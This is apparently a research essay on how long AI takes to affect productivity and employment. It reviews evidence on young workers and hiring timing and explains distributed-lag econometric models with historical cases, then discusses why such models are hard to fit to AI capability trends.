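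The latest official figures, from 5 November 2026, support neither a boom nor a slump. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, with output up 3.7% and hours worked up 0.1%. Officials have since raised their estimate of third-quarter GDP growth, so the productivity figure will probably rise too. Growth over the full year was a more ordinary 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

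Productivity growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Growth over the past year matches the post-2019 average, and that period began three years before ChatGPT was released. This supports Carollo and colleagues, but it can't rule out an effect of AI, because without AI, growth might have fallen back to 1.5% as whatever raised it after 2019 wore off.

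### Young workers

AI's effect on total employment also appears small. SIEPR divides workers into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of their work AI could do. Since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. In the four-country survey, more than 90% of executives saw no effect on their own firm's employment. On average, the executives expect AI to reduce it by 0.7% over the next three years.

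The evidence of harm mostly concerns people early in their careers. In a 2025 Stanford study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP, which cover enough people to track narrow groups such as software developers aged 22 to 25. The government's household survey is too small for this. The researchers ranked occupations by exposure to AI and compared employment trends by age. According to the Brookings Institution's summary, employment fell more for young workers in highly exposed occupations, while exposure made little difference for older workers.

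Yotzov and colleagues cite that study as finding a 16% fall in the relative employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations. The estimate allows for shocks to individual firms by comparing exposed jobs with other jobs at the same company. If a company has a bad year and cuts every kind of job equally, those cuts don't count as an effect of AI.

An effect on young workers is plausible because junior employees often do routine research and writing that AI can now do, and a firm can reduce their number just by not replacing those who leave or are promoted. British executives who expect AI to reduce employment say about two thirds of the reduction will come from hiring fewer people. Hiring fewer new graduates would barely affect the national unemployment rate for some time, since they are a small part of the workforce.

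### Hiring fell before ChatGPT

The main objection to the Stanford study is about timing. Brookings describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who find that job advertisements did fall more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November. Frank and colleagues found much the same. Iscenko and Millet think the timing fits better with interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic. Remote work may have played a part too, because new employees learn more slowly when they rarely meet their colleagues, which makes experienced people more attractive to hire.

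Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen responded by adding controls for some of these influences. SIEPR reports that, with the controls, the decline among young workers isn't notable until 2024. That is a more believable date for an effect of AI, since models had improved a great deal by then and many more firms used them. The new results also suggest that employers took more than a year to react to ChatGPT, rather than reacting almost at once as the original results suggested.

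A similar problem affects *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026). Johnston and Makridis use administrative records on nearly all US employers to compare industries and states by how exposed their jobs are to AI. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raises output by 7%. It also raises employment by 4% where AI probably needs a person working with it, but they find no significant change in employment where AI can do the work alone. The effects begin in 2021, which they say is when AI tools for businesses entered the market.

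GitHub Copilot, the first widely used coding assistant built on a language model, came out in June 2022, and ChatGPT followed that November. In February 2024, a Census Bureau survey found that only 5% of firms, employing 9% of workers, used AI. If firms with AI produced a tenth of an industry's output, they would have had to increase their own output by 70% to raise the industry's by 7%. That is a very large increase, even though the survey missed some AI use because it asked only about AI used to produce goods and services.

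Johnston and Makridis control for anything that affected a whole industry or a whole state in a given year, such as a national boom in software. Their comparison therefore depends on differences between states within the same industry, and those differences were unusual in 2021. Jobs exposed to AI are mostly desk jobs, which people could do from home. If a state's firms recovered faster from the pandemic because more of their staff worked at desks, the difference could look like an effect of AI.

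Measuring AI's effect from too early a date can distort estimates of both its size and its timing. Suppose that higher interest rates reduce hiring in exposed jobs, relative to other jobs, by one percentage point a quarter from spring 2022 to the end of 2023. AI then reduces it by one point a quarter from the start of 2024. On a graph, the combined decline is a single straight line. An economist who counts from the end of 2022 would conclude that AI had reduced hiring by eight points by the end of 2024 and that its effect began immediately. In fact, AI caused only four of those points, starting a year later.

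To guard against this, economists check whether the two groups were already diverging before the supposed cause arrived. Demirer and colleagues checked every outcome, from lines of code to releases, and found no divergence. That is one reason their results are more reliable than those of the employment studies. They also knew when each developer had started using AI, whereas researchers studying exposed occupations have to assume a single start date for everyone.

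An effect can sometimes precede its cause because people act on what they expect. A firm that expects AI to do junior work next year may stop hiring juniors now. This could explain some of the fall in hiring since 2023, when most employers had heard of AI, but probably not a fall in early 2022. Researchers can also attribute an early effect to an earlier technology, as Johnston and Makridis do with the business tools of 2021 and Bontadini and colleagues do with the transformer. They may be right, but the delay after that earlier technology is little evidence of how soon employers respond to a new language model.

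Of the employment results, the decline among young workers from 2024 is the easiest to reconcile with what AI could do and who was using it. But adding the controls moved the estimated start of the decline by more than a year, which is about as long as the delay the result now implies.

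## How distributed-lag models estimate a delay

Even a correct starting date leaves open how much of an effect comes in the first year and how much in the fifth. Macroeconomists estimate this with distributed-lag models, which are regressions of an outcome on the current and past values of its cause. For quarterly data and effects that last at most $q$ quarters after the change, the model is

$$y_t = a + b_0x_t + b_1x_{t-1} + \dots + b_qx_{t-q} + e_t.$$

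Here $y_t$ is the outcome in quarter $t$, $x_t$ is the cause, $a$ is a constant, and $e_t$ is everything else that moves the outcome. If $x$ is one unit higher for a single quarter, the outcome is $b_0$ higher in that quarter, $b_1$ higher in the next, and so on. If $x$ rises by one unit and stays there, these effects add up to the long-run multiplier $B$. The lag weights $w_s$ and the mean lag follow from them:

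$$B=\sum_{s=0}^{q} b_s, \qquad w_s=\frac{b_s}{B}, \qquad \text{mean lag}=\sum_{s=0}^{q} s\,w_s.$$

The course notes *Time Series Regression* include an example based on Okun's law, the tendency of unemployment to fall when output grows quickly. The example estimates the effect of US GDP growth on the change in the unemployment rate, using 308 quarters of data from 1948 to 2025. An extra percentage point of growth in one quarter lowers unemployment by 0.44 points in that quarter and by another 0.09 points in the next. A further lag adds nothing measurable. The total effect is 0.53 points, with lag weights of 83% for the first quarter and 17% for the second, and the mean lag is 0.17 quarters, or about two weeks.

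These estimates are unbiased only if the other influences in $e_t$ are unrelated to past, current and future values of $x$. The condition on future values fails whenever the outcome affects later values of $x$. For example, a firm that has a good year may buy more computers the next year, and a regression estimate could then mix the effect of computers on profits with the effect of profits on computer purchases.

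### Why the timing is harder to estimate than the total

Okun's law is an easy case because GDP growth in one quarter is only weakly related to growth in the next. Measures of technology tend to move much more smoothly. Suppose $x$ rises by the same amount $g$ every quarter, so that $x_{t-1}=x_t-g$. In a model with one lag,

$$b_0x_t+b_1x_{t-1}=(b_0+b_1)\,x_t-b_1g.$$

The last term never changes, so the regression merges it with the constant $a$. Every way of dividing the total between $b_0$ and $b_1$ then fits the data equally well. The same thing happened in the formula that links AI revenue to the capability index, where the reference value $R_0$ absorbed a six-month lag.

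Real series are less regular, but the problem remains when successive values are highly correlated. If $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$ have correlation $r$, the standard errors are proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\ \text{ for } b_0 \text{ and for } b_1, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+r}}\ \text{ for } b_0+b_1.$$

If the current and previous quarters' values have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of each coefficient is about 7.1 times what it would be with uncorrelated values. The standard error of the total effect, which is the sum of the two coefficients, is about 1.0 times that same baseline. A researcher could therefore know the total effect quite precisely and still have almost no idea whether it came immediately or a quarter later. Estimating each coefficient as precisely as with uncorrelated values would take about 50 times as much data. With many lags, the fitted coefficients often jump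 between large positive and large negative numbers that have no economic meaning.

Economists usually respond by assuming something about the shape of the delay, which leaves fewer numbers to estimate. The economist Zvi Griliches, quoted in *The Economic Returns to U.S. Public Agricultural Research* (Alston, Andersen and colleagues, 2010), advised researchers to choose the shape from prior knowledge because "our desires have to be kept within the bounds of our means".

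### Koyck's geometric weights

In 1954 the Dutch economist Leendert Koyck proposed that each effect should be a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the one before. This fraction, between 0 and 1, is the persistence of the effect. The effects never quite end:

$$y_t=a+bx_t+b\lambda x_{t-1}+b\lambda^2x_{t-2}+\dots+e_t.$$

The infinite sum looks impossible to estimate, but there is a way to remove it. Write the same equation for the previous quarter and multiply it by $\lambda$:

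$$\lambda y_{t-1}=\lambda a+b\lambda x_{t-1}+b\lambda^2x_{t-2}+\dots+\lambda e_{t-1}.$$

Every past value of $x$ now has the same coefficient in both equations. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

$$y_t=(1-\lambda)a+\lambda y_{t-1}+bx_t+(e_t-\lambda e_{t-1}).$$

The pattern of delay now depends only on $\lambda$, the coefficient of last quarter's outcome. The long-run multiplier is $b/(1-\lambda)$, and the weight on a lag of $s$ quarters is $(1-\lambda)\lambda^s$. The mean lag is $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ quarters, and the share of the effect that arrives in the first $n$ quarters is $1-\lambda^n$.

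If persistence is 0.8, 20% of the effect occurs in the quarter when $x$ changes, and 16%, 12.8% and 10.2% occur in the next three quarters. This means 59% of the effect occurs within a year, and the mean lag is $0.8/0.2$, or 4 quarters. Slightly higher persistence makes the delay much longer. The last column is based on an assumed immediate effect $b$ of 0.1.

| Persistence | Mean lag, in quarters | Share of effect in first four quarters | Quarters until 90% has arrived | Long-run multiplier |
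| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 4 | 59% | 11 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 34% | 22 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 19% | 45 | 2.0 |

When persistence ($\lambda$) rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the mean lag grows by two and a half years and the total effect doubles. If a researcher estimates persistence at 0.90 with a standard error of 0.03, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.84 to 0.96, so the mean lag could be anywhere from 16 months to six years. If the combined errors in the last equation are independent and $x$ explains little of the outcome, the standard error of $\lambda$ is roughly $\sqrt{(1-\lambda^2)/T}$ with $T$ quarters of data. Even 0.03 would therefore be a good result, since it would take about 210 quarters, or more than fifty years, of data.

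Estimates of persistence can also be biased, because the combined error contains $e_{t-1}$, which helped determine $y_{t-1}$, one of the explanatory variables. *Time Series Regression* warns that ordinary least squares is then biased even in large samples. If the original errors are independent, the estimated persistence is too low and the delay looks too short. If they are more persistent than the response to $x$, the estimate is too high and the delay looks too long. For instance, a long boom with an unrelated cause keeps productivity high from one quarter to the next, and the regression attributes this to a slow response to technology.

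Koyck's model also assumes that the immediate effect is the largest, so no value of $\lambda$ can produce a J-curve or the slow start in Peng's regressions on computers.

### Effects that build up before they fade

In 1965 Shirley Almon, who was studying how long US manufacturers took to spend money they had set aside for new plant and equipment, proposed weights that lie on a smooth curve. If the curve is a quadratic, then $b_s=c_0+c_1s+c_2s^2$, and the model becomes

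$$y_t=a+c_0\sum_{s=0}^{q} x_{t-s}+c_1\sum_{s=0}^{q} s\,x_{t-s}+c_2\sum_{s=0}^{q} s^2x_{t-s}+e_t.$$

With 20 quarters of lags, this version needs three coefficients for $x$ instead of 21. The effects can rise and then fall, or start below zero and turn positive. The researcher still has to choose the maximum lag and the type of curve, and a bad choice can create a peak that isn't in the data.

An autoregressive distributed-lag model keeps Koyck's use of past outcomes but adds past values of the cause:

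$$y_t=\alpha+\rho y_{t-1}+\gamma_0x_t+\gamma_1x_{t-1}+v_t.$$

The immediate effect is $\gamma_0$, the next is $\gamma_1+\rho\gamma_0$, and each one after that is $\rho$ times the one before. With $\gamma_0=0.1$, $\gamma_1=0.3$ and $\rho=0.8$, the effects are 0.10, 0.38, 0.30, 0.24 and so on, so they peak after one quarter instead of immediately. The long-run multiplier is $(\gamma_0+\gamma_1)/(1-\rho)$, or 2 in this example. Adding more lags allows a later peak, but the effects still eventually shrink geometrically, so the estimated delay is nearly as sensitive to $\rho$ as Koyck's is to $\lambda$.

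For Okun's law, the extra term makes little difference. *Time Series Regression* estimates $\rho$ at −0.06, with a standard error of 0.06, and adding the term changes the long-run multiplier only from −0.53 to −0.52. When different models agree this closely, the choice of lag shape probably has little effect on the result.

Òscar Jordà's local projections, which he proposed in 2005, avoid choosing a shape. A researcher runs a separate regression for each horizon $h$, the number of quarters after a shock:

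$$y_{t+h}=a_h+\beta_hu_t+\text{controls}+e_{t+h}, \qquad h=0,1,2,\dots$$

The shock $u_t$ is a change in the cause that the outcome did not produce, and the controls usually include recent values of the outcome. Plotting $\beta_0,\beta_1,\beta_2,\dots$ shows how the effect develops. Here an error in the one-quarter estimate does not carry over to the twenty-quarter estimate, whereas in a Koyck model an error in $\lambda$ affects the estimates at every horizon.

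This flexibility requires a lot of data. In a series of 60 quarters, only the first 40 shocks have a known outcome 20 quarters later. Those outcomes also overlap heavily, because the series contains only three separate periods of 20 quarters. Estimates at long horizons are therefore often very noisy. Finding the shocks can be even harder than getting enough data. Economists who study monetary policy often use interest-rate changes that surprised financial markets, but few technologies arrive as a series of surprises with known dates.

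### Computers across industries

Basu and Fernald (2006), in *Information and Communications Technology as a General-Purpose Technology*, used past investment to explain why total factor productivity (TFP) growth rose in US industries that didn't produce computers or similar equipment, from 0.8% a year in the late 1990s to 2.0% in 2000–04. Cheaper computers alone should have raised labour productivity in these industries, but not TFP. They suspected that the increase came from earlier reorganisation that nobody had measured.

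As in the J-curve, their model predicts that buying computers and reorganising around them lowers measured TFP at first and raises it later. They tested the prediction on 37 industries that use computers, software and communications equipment but don't make them, with the result

$$\text{change in TFP growth}=-0.58+7.15\,k_{1987\text{–}2000}-5.12\,k_{2000\text{–}04}.$$

The change in TFP growth is measured between the 1990s and 2000–04, and $k$ is the equipment's average growth in each period multiplied by its share of the industry's output. Multiplying by the share matters because rapid growth in a tiny stock of computers is unlikely to involve much reorganisation.

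If this equipment accounts for 2% of output in two industries, and the first increased its stock five percentage points a year faster than the second from 1987 to 2000, the first industry's $k$ would be 0.1 points higher. If both invested equally after 2000, the regression predicts that the first industry's TFP growth would later rise by 0.7 points a year more than the second's.

The positive coefficient on earlier investment is more than three times its standard error of 2.27. The negative coefficient on current investment has a standard error of 3.03, so it could be zero, but it becomes larger in magnitude and statistically significant when Basu and Fernald leave out three unusual industries. Current and earlier investment together explain 22% of the variation among industries.

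Leaving out either period could give a misleading answer. Industries that invested heavily in the 1990s tended to keep doing so, so a regression on current investment alone would mix a delayed gain with a current loss, and its coefficient could have either sign. This may be why earlier industry studies rarely found much connection between computers and TFP. A study that compares AI use with productivity in the same year could have the same problem.

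The mean lag also stops being useful when effects change sign. If we treat the two periods as lags of zero and one, the total effect is $7.15-5.12=2.03$, so the weights are about −2.5 and 3.5. The mean lag is then 3.5 periods, although the longest lag in the model is one period. For a technology that first lowers measured productivity, a graph of the effect over time is more informative than an average delay.

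Basu and Fernald describe the delay as 5 to 15 years. The range is wide partly because they treated the thirteen years before 2000 as a single period. When they separated the early and late 1990s, the two investment measures were so closely correlated that neither coefficient was statistically significant. They call the results preliminary. With 37 observations and ordinary least squares, they couldn't rule out that industries with good prospects had bought more computers.

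### Computers inside firms

Firm-level data allow a more direct comparison of short and long intervals. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), in *Computing Productivity*, analysed 599 large US firms from 1987 to 1994. Over intervals of one to seven years, they compared the growth in each firm's stock of computers with the growth in output that its labour and ordinary capital could not explain. If a firm buys computers in one year and finishes reorganising three years later, a one-year interval misses most of the gain, but a longer one can include both the purchase and the result.

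The table gives the percentage rise in output associated with a 1% rise in computer capital. The last column uses only the part of computer growth that the researchers could predict from other variables, such as bond yields and the share of a firm's PCs already on a network.

| Interval | Basic estimate | Standard error | Estimate from predicted computer growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.020 |
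| 2 years | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| 3 years | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.034 |
| 4 years | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.023 |
| 5 years | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| 6 years | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| 7 years | 0.028 | 0.015 | 0.036 |

Computers accounted for about 1% of these firms' costs, so an estimate near 0.010 means they contributed roughly what they cost. Over seven years they contributed nearly three times as much. Brynjolfsson and Hitt think the later gains came from computers combined with the organisational changes firms made around them. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003), the published version of the study, covers 527 firms and reaches a similar conclusion, with contributions up to five times as large over five to seven years as over one.

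Errors in counting computers could produce the same pattern even if there were no delay. If a survey overstates a firm's computers by 10% one year and counts them correctly the next, the error badly distorts the one-year change. It matters much less over seven years, when the stock has grown several times over. Estimates over short intervals would then understate the effect of computers.

Using predicted computer growth should remove this kind of error, provided the predictors affect output only through computer growth. The one-year estimate then nearly doubles. Brynjolfsson and Hitt still see an upward trend in these results, but it is hard to see in their table because the estimates for four to six years are no higher than those for two and three. The standard errors are too large to rule out a moderate delay. The study is good evidence that computers eventually returned more than they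 cost, but weaker evidence of how long that took.

### Fifty years of farm research

Alston and colleagues estimated a much longer delay, between public spending on US agricultural research and farm productivity. They had annual productivity figures for 48 states from 1949 to 2002 and spending records back to 1890. They needed the early records so that their model could allow each year's research to affect productivity for up to 50 years.

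Even this much data is too little to estimate every effect separately. A farm in one state can benefit from research in any of the 48 states or at the US Department of Agriculture. With 51 annual effects for each of these 49 sources, the model would need 2,499 coefficients, even if every state responded to each source in the same way. The productivity figures provide only 2,592 observations.

The researchers therefore combined research from other states according to how similar their farm products were, so that dairy research in New York counted for more in other dairy states. They also assumed that every state's research had the same pattern of delay, with lag weights from a gamma distribution:

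$$w_k=\frac{(k+1)^{\delta/(1-\delta)}\lambda^k}{\sum_{j=0}^{50}(j+1)^{\delta/(1-\delta)}\lambda^j}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of years since the spending. If $\delta$ is zero, the weights are Koyck's, cut off after 50 years. A higher $\delta$ moves the peak later. For example, with $\delta=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.7$, the effect peaks after 24 years, and less than 1% of the total effect arrives in the first ten. The researchers estimated $\delta$ and $\lambda$ from the data but chose the 50-year limit beforehand, based partly on earlier work.

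They concluded that the delay was longer than many earlier studies had allowed, and that using the wrong lag pattern could seriously bias estimates of the value of research. On average, each dollar spent on a state's research returned $21 to that state, or $32 including benefits to other states. Because the benefits took so long to arrive, these returns amounted to only 9% and 10% a year, respectively.

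*R&D lags in economic models* (Wang, Alston and Pardey, 2025) compares several patterns of delay using long-run US farm data. It favors the 50-year gamma pattern and rejects the models that economists usually apply to industrial research and economic growth. A staff-paper version estimates that a 1% increase in the stock of research knowledge raises farm productivity by 0.28%. *Slow Magic* (Alston, Pardey and colleagues, 2023), a review of the same question, argues that many economists overlook how long research takes to affect productivity and how long the effect lasts.

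This delay starts when governments pay for research, so it includes the time scientists need to discover something useful and the time farmers take to adopt it. A delay measured from the release of a finished product would be shorter. Farm research can also take longer than software development because scientists have to wait for crops to grow.

### Counting books about new technology

In work published in 2011, the economist Michelle Alexopoulos measured technological change by counting new books about technology, partly from the Library of Congress catalogue. Publishers bring out manuals when they expect people to start using a product, so a delay measured from the books starts closer to the product's commercial arrival than one measured from patents or research spending, which can come years earlier.

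Alexopoulos used a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its own past and on the past of the others. She treated the part of each year's book count that past data couldn't predict as a technology shock, then used the equations to estimate what usually follows such a shock. She found that TFP and investment rose after an unexpected increase in technology titles, as did employment, though less strongly. Books on information technology were an important part of the result.

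A count of books gives a manual for a trivial product the same weight as one for a major invention. Publishers may also bring out more books when they expect the economy to grow, and past data may not capture everything they know. But the timing can be estimated because the count rises and falls unexpectedly, whereas growth by the same percentage every year would have left no shocks to follow.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt got their variation from differences among firms, and Alston and colleagues got theirs from differences among states over more than a century of spending. Additional firms or states help only if they differ in when or how much they invest, and they can't make up for missing years. With thousands more firms, Brynjolfsson and Hitt could have measured the seven-year effect more precisely, but data from 1987 to 1994 could not have shown the effect of a computer after ten years.

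## Whether these models can be fitted to AI trends

A researcher could estimate how long AI takes to affect productivity with a distributed-lag model, using the capability index as the cause and output per hour as the outcome. The main obstacle is that the index has risen so steadily that different delays would fit the data about equally well.

### Why a steady rise hides the delay

Suppose the index starts at $C_0$ and rises by $g$ points a year. With lag weights $w_s$, long-run multiplier $B$ and mean lag $\mu$ in years, the outcome is

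$$y_t=a+B\sum_s w_s\,\big(C_0+g(t-s)\big)=(a+BC_0-Bg\mu)+Bg\,t.$$

The slope, $Bg$, is the same for every delay. The mean lag changes only the intercept, and a different value of the unknown constant $a$ can offset that change. If the index rises by 14 points a year and each point eventually adds 0.1% to productivity, productivity rises by 1.4% a year whether the mean lag is one year or five. The line is 5.6% lower with the five-year lag than with the one-year lag, but a researcher sees only one line and, without knowing $a$, can't tell from its height which lag produced it.

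Exponential growth similarly makes a delay hard to detect, because the delay changes only the constant in the growth formula. A six-month lag had this effect on the AI Futures Project's revenue formula.

### What a bend would reveal

The delay becomes visible if capability starts to rise faster. Suppose the index reaches $C_T$ at date $T$, where its slope changes from $g_1$ to $g_2$. Before the change, and again once every lag has passed, the outcome follows a straight line:

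$$\text{old line: } a+B\,[C_T+g_1(t-T-\mu)], \qquad \text{new line: } a+B\,[C_T+g_2(t-T-\mu)].$$

The lines cross at $t=T+\mu$, exactly one mean lag after the bend, whatever the lag weights. The constant $a$ cancels because it is the same in both lines.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best index score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The outcome's old and new trend lines should cross in October 2025 if the mean lag is 18 months, or in April 2027 if it is three years.

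The crossing would become visible in the outcome data only some time after it happened. If the effects follow Koyck's geometric pattern with a mean lag of 18 months, 90% of the change in the outcome's slope arrives only after 41 months, in September 2027. With a mean lag of three years, it takes until early 2031. In the meantime, the outcome curves gradually from the old line towards the new one.

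Applying the test too early makes the delay look short. Suppose the true mean lag is three years and the data contain no noise. In November 2026, a line drawn along the latest part of the curve would cross the old trend in about May 2025, which implies a delay of 13 months instead of 36.

Noise in the productivity data makes a change in trend take much longer to detect. The American executives in the four-country survey expect AI to raise productivity by 2.3% over three years, or roughly 0.05% for each index point at the current pace. If the index rose 7 points a year faster, annual productivity growth would increase by only about 0.35 percentage points. With Kahn and Rich's figure for quarterly noise, that increase would take about 130 years to reach twice its standard error, even if economists knew the old trend exactly.

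Revenue should show the acceleration much sooner. If revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points, as in the AI Futures Project's relation, the leading developer's revenue should grow about 3.4-fold a year before the acceleration and tenfold a year after it. But one company's revenue can also accelerate because it takes customers from rivals, so the test would need revenue data for the whole market.

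The test assumes that the outcome depends linearly on the index, that the effect size and lag weights stay constant, and that nothing else changes the trend. Any of these assumptions could fail. If agents made each index point more useful to firms in 2025, productivity would accelerate even without a bend in capability. Tariffs and tighter immigration policy may also have affected US productivity in 2025, close to the date an 18-month lag predicts.

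### When the bend happened

If the date of the bend is wrong, the estimated delay will be wrong by the same amount. METR's time horizon accelerated in October 2024, six months after the index did, so measuring from that date would shorten any estimated delay by six months.

A sudden jump in capability shifts the result too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible trends on four measures, mainly by how well each predicted the six months after the data it had seen. On three of the measures, the best description was one line for reasoning models and another for older models, with a jump between them. If the jump is $J$ points, the outcome's trend lines cross at

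$$t=T+\mu-\frac{J}{g_2-g_1}.$$

Straight lines fitted to the record-setting models in Epoch AI's September 2026 data give a slope of about 6 points a year before the break, a jump of about 5 points, and a slope of about 14 points a year afterward. The two lines therefore cross about seven months before the jump. A researcher who measured the lag from OpenAI's release of o1-preview in September 2024 and ignored the jump would underestimate the mean lag by the same amount. Seven months before that release is February 2024, which is close to Epoch AI's other date of April 2024, so the two dates may mark the same change.

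Several smoothly accelerating curves also performed well on individual measures, and Epoch AI could not settle on an exact growth rate. A smooth curve has no distinct bend that a researcher could date. The outcome's slope would still follow the index's slope from $\mu$ years earlier, but a researcher would have to estimate the delay from slight curvature in a noisy series.

The fourth measure, from a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Only about a year of its results predates reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. If progress was steadier on tasks such as advising clients or managing staff, economists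 should expect production to accelerate in software but perhaps not in most other industries.

### How much a point is worth

The bend test also requires one index point to represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Benchmark results are much stronger evidence of which model is better than of how much better it is. The index calculates the gaps between models by assuming that scores on every benchmark rise with capability along an S-shaped curve that differs between benchmarks only in position and steepness. A different type of curve could fit the results about as well but make some gaps larger and others smaller.

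Changing the scale could create a bend in the trend or remove one. If four models released a year apart scored 120, 128, 136 and 151, progress would look nearly twice as fast in the last year as in the earlier ones. If another scale kept the models in the same order but scored them 120, 130, 140 and 150, progress would look steady. The order alone can't show which scale is right. These numbers are invented, and the real index has far more data to limit such changes.

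Part of the acceleration in 2024 could also come from a change in which benchmarks the index includes. Many newer ones concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are what reasoning models do best. The index's agreement with METR's time horizon is weaker confirmation than it seems, because METR's tasks are also mostly technical.

The scores change even when the method stays the same. Meta's Llama 3-70B scores 119.1 in Epoch AI's data on the acceleration and 122.6 in its September 2026 data, a difference of about three months of progress at the current pace. Scores for the leading models changed less, but many small revisions could still alter the slope of a trend.

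A scale on which equal steps have equal effects on output might be more useful for an economic model. But researchers can't choose a scale just because it makes the relation linear, since with a flexible enough scale they could make almost any rising outcome fit any delay.

### Too few quarters

Epoch AI advises caution with index values from before 2023. Leaving those out gives 15 quarters of data, from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026. A model that allows effects to last three years needs the capability values for the current quarter and the previous 12 for every observation. Only three quarters have all 13 values, but the model has 14 coefficients to estimate.

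Assuming a shape for the lag weights reduces the number of coefficients but not the risk of a spurious result. In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of unrelated random walks. Standard regressions showed a statistically significant relationship about three quarters of the time. The capability index has risen since 2023, so it would correlate strongly with nearly anything else that rose over the same period, such as the price of gold.

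The usual remedy is to study changes instead of levels. If capability rose by the same amount each quarter, the changes would all be identical and couldn't be used to estimate the delay. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose unevenly, by 6.6 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by only 2.0 in the first quarter of 2025, but the differences between quarters are comparable to the errors in the scores. The 90% interval for the record holder in March 2025, an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, runs from 142.6 to 147.3. Errors of this size would generally make a regression understate the effect of capability and could also make the effect appear in the wrong quarter.

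### Money that flows back into capability

More capable AI earns more revenue, which helps fund the research and compute that raise capability again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this loop in its model of AI progress. In a regression, high revenue this year can therefore correlate with high capability this year, because customers like the product, and with high capability next year, because the developer bought more chips.

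Researchers could test whether revenue is funding later capability gains, or investors are anticipating them, by adding future capability to the regression. If next year's capability index appears to explain this year's revenue, at least one of these is probably happening. But when capability and revenue both rise steadily, future and past capability explain revenue equally well, so the test can't separate their effects.

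The feedback is a smaller concern for national productivity, because a productive year for hospitals or farms has little effect on how many chips OpenAI can buy. The feedback problem is worst for developers' revenue, which is also the outcome that responds most visibly to AI.

Investment makes GDP hard to fit to AI trends because it can come before the capability it pays for. A semiconductor factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, according to earlier research cited in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy. Data centres also count towards GDP while they are being built. A regression could therefore show GDP responding to better models immediately, or even before they exist, although no customer has become more productive. Leaving construction and computer equipment out of output would help, but firms may also hire or cut staff in anticipation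 of new models.

### Comparing occupations, releases and models

Comparing workers in exposed and unexposed occupations removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as a national recession. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, treat ChatGPT's sudden release as a natural experiment. Their results suggest that pay adjusted first and that few workers moved between occupations. Employment data alone could therefore show a longer delay than wage data.

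This comparison can date the start of an effect more reliably than it can measure the delay, because AI capability kept rising after ChatGPT's release. If employment in exposed jobs falls behind by one percentage point a year for four years, the release might have had a four-point effect spread over that time, or each year's better models might have had an immediate one-point effect. Both explanations produce the same graph but imply very different delays.

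The comparison group can change too. If 1% of workers in exposed jobs move to unexposed ones, and the two groups are the same size, the employment gap between them widens by two percentage points even though total employment hasn't changed. Advertisements for exposed jobs were also already falling before ChatGPT, so some of the gap has another cause.

A stronger design would compare skills that improved at different times. If AI models became good at coding in one year and at bookkeeping two years later, and employment of bookkeepers changed two years after employment of programmers, a shared cause such as interest rates would be a poor explanation. The comparison would also give two estimates of the delay. Researchers would need separate capability measures for each kind of work, but most current benchmarks cover programming and mathematics much better than bookkeeping.

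Local projections could instead trace what happens after each model release. Financial prices suit this method because markets respond within days. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases by frontier developers and 36 by others. From the day before a frontier release to the day after, shares with high exposure to AI gained about 1.1% relative to those with low exposure, adjusted for overall market movements. The figure was 0.3% for the other releases.

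Investors often learn about a model before or after its release. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) starts measuring 15 days before each release, and repeats its analysis of government bond yields controlling for market volatility and news sentiment. The share-price study dates the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to 27 January 2025, when US markets reacted to it, rather than to its release a week earlier. That is reasonable if investors had missed the news, but choosing a date because prices moved makes the study more likely to find an effect.

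Share prices reflect expected profits, so a rise on the day a model is released doesn't mean that productivity will follow soon. Productivity responds too slowly for this method. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. Two years after any one release, its effects would be mixed with those of a dozen or more later ones.

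Experiments avoid the overlap by giving people different models at the same time. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) did this with tasks in consulting, data analysis and management. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 6.3% reduction in task time. Better models also produced better work on their own, but the work of people using them did not improve from one model generation to the next. The result is an estimate of how much capability can help with a task, unaffected by national trends or feedback from revenue. The experiment did not measure how long a firm takes to change its other work.

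One search of a large preprint archive for papers since 2025 found no distributed-lag model that links AI capability to economic outcomes. The search did not cover safety data and could have missed relevant papers. If economists have published no such model, the short record and steady trends would be enough to explain why.

### GATE

The alternative is to specify how compute leads to output and then simulate the result. Forecasts that do this are rare. Cunningham (2025) noted in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* that there are many more published forecasts of AI capability than of its economic effects, and that two prominent academic estimates effectively assume AI won't improve.

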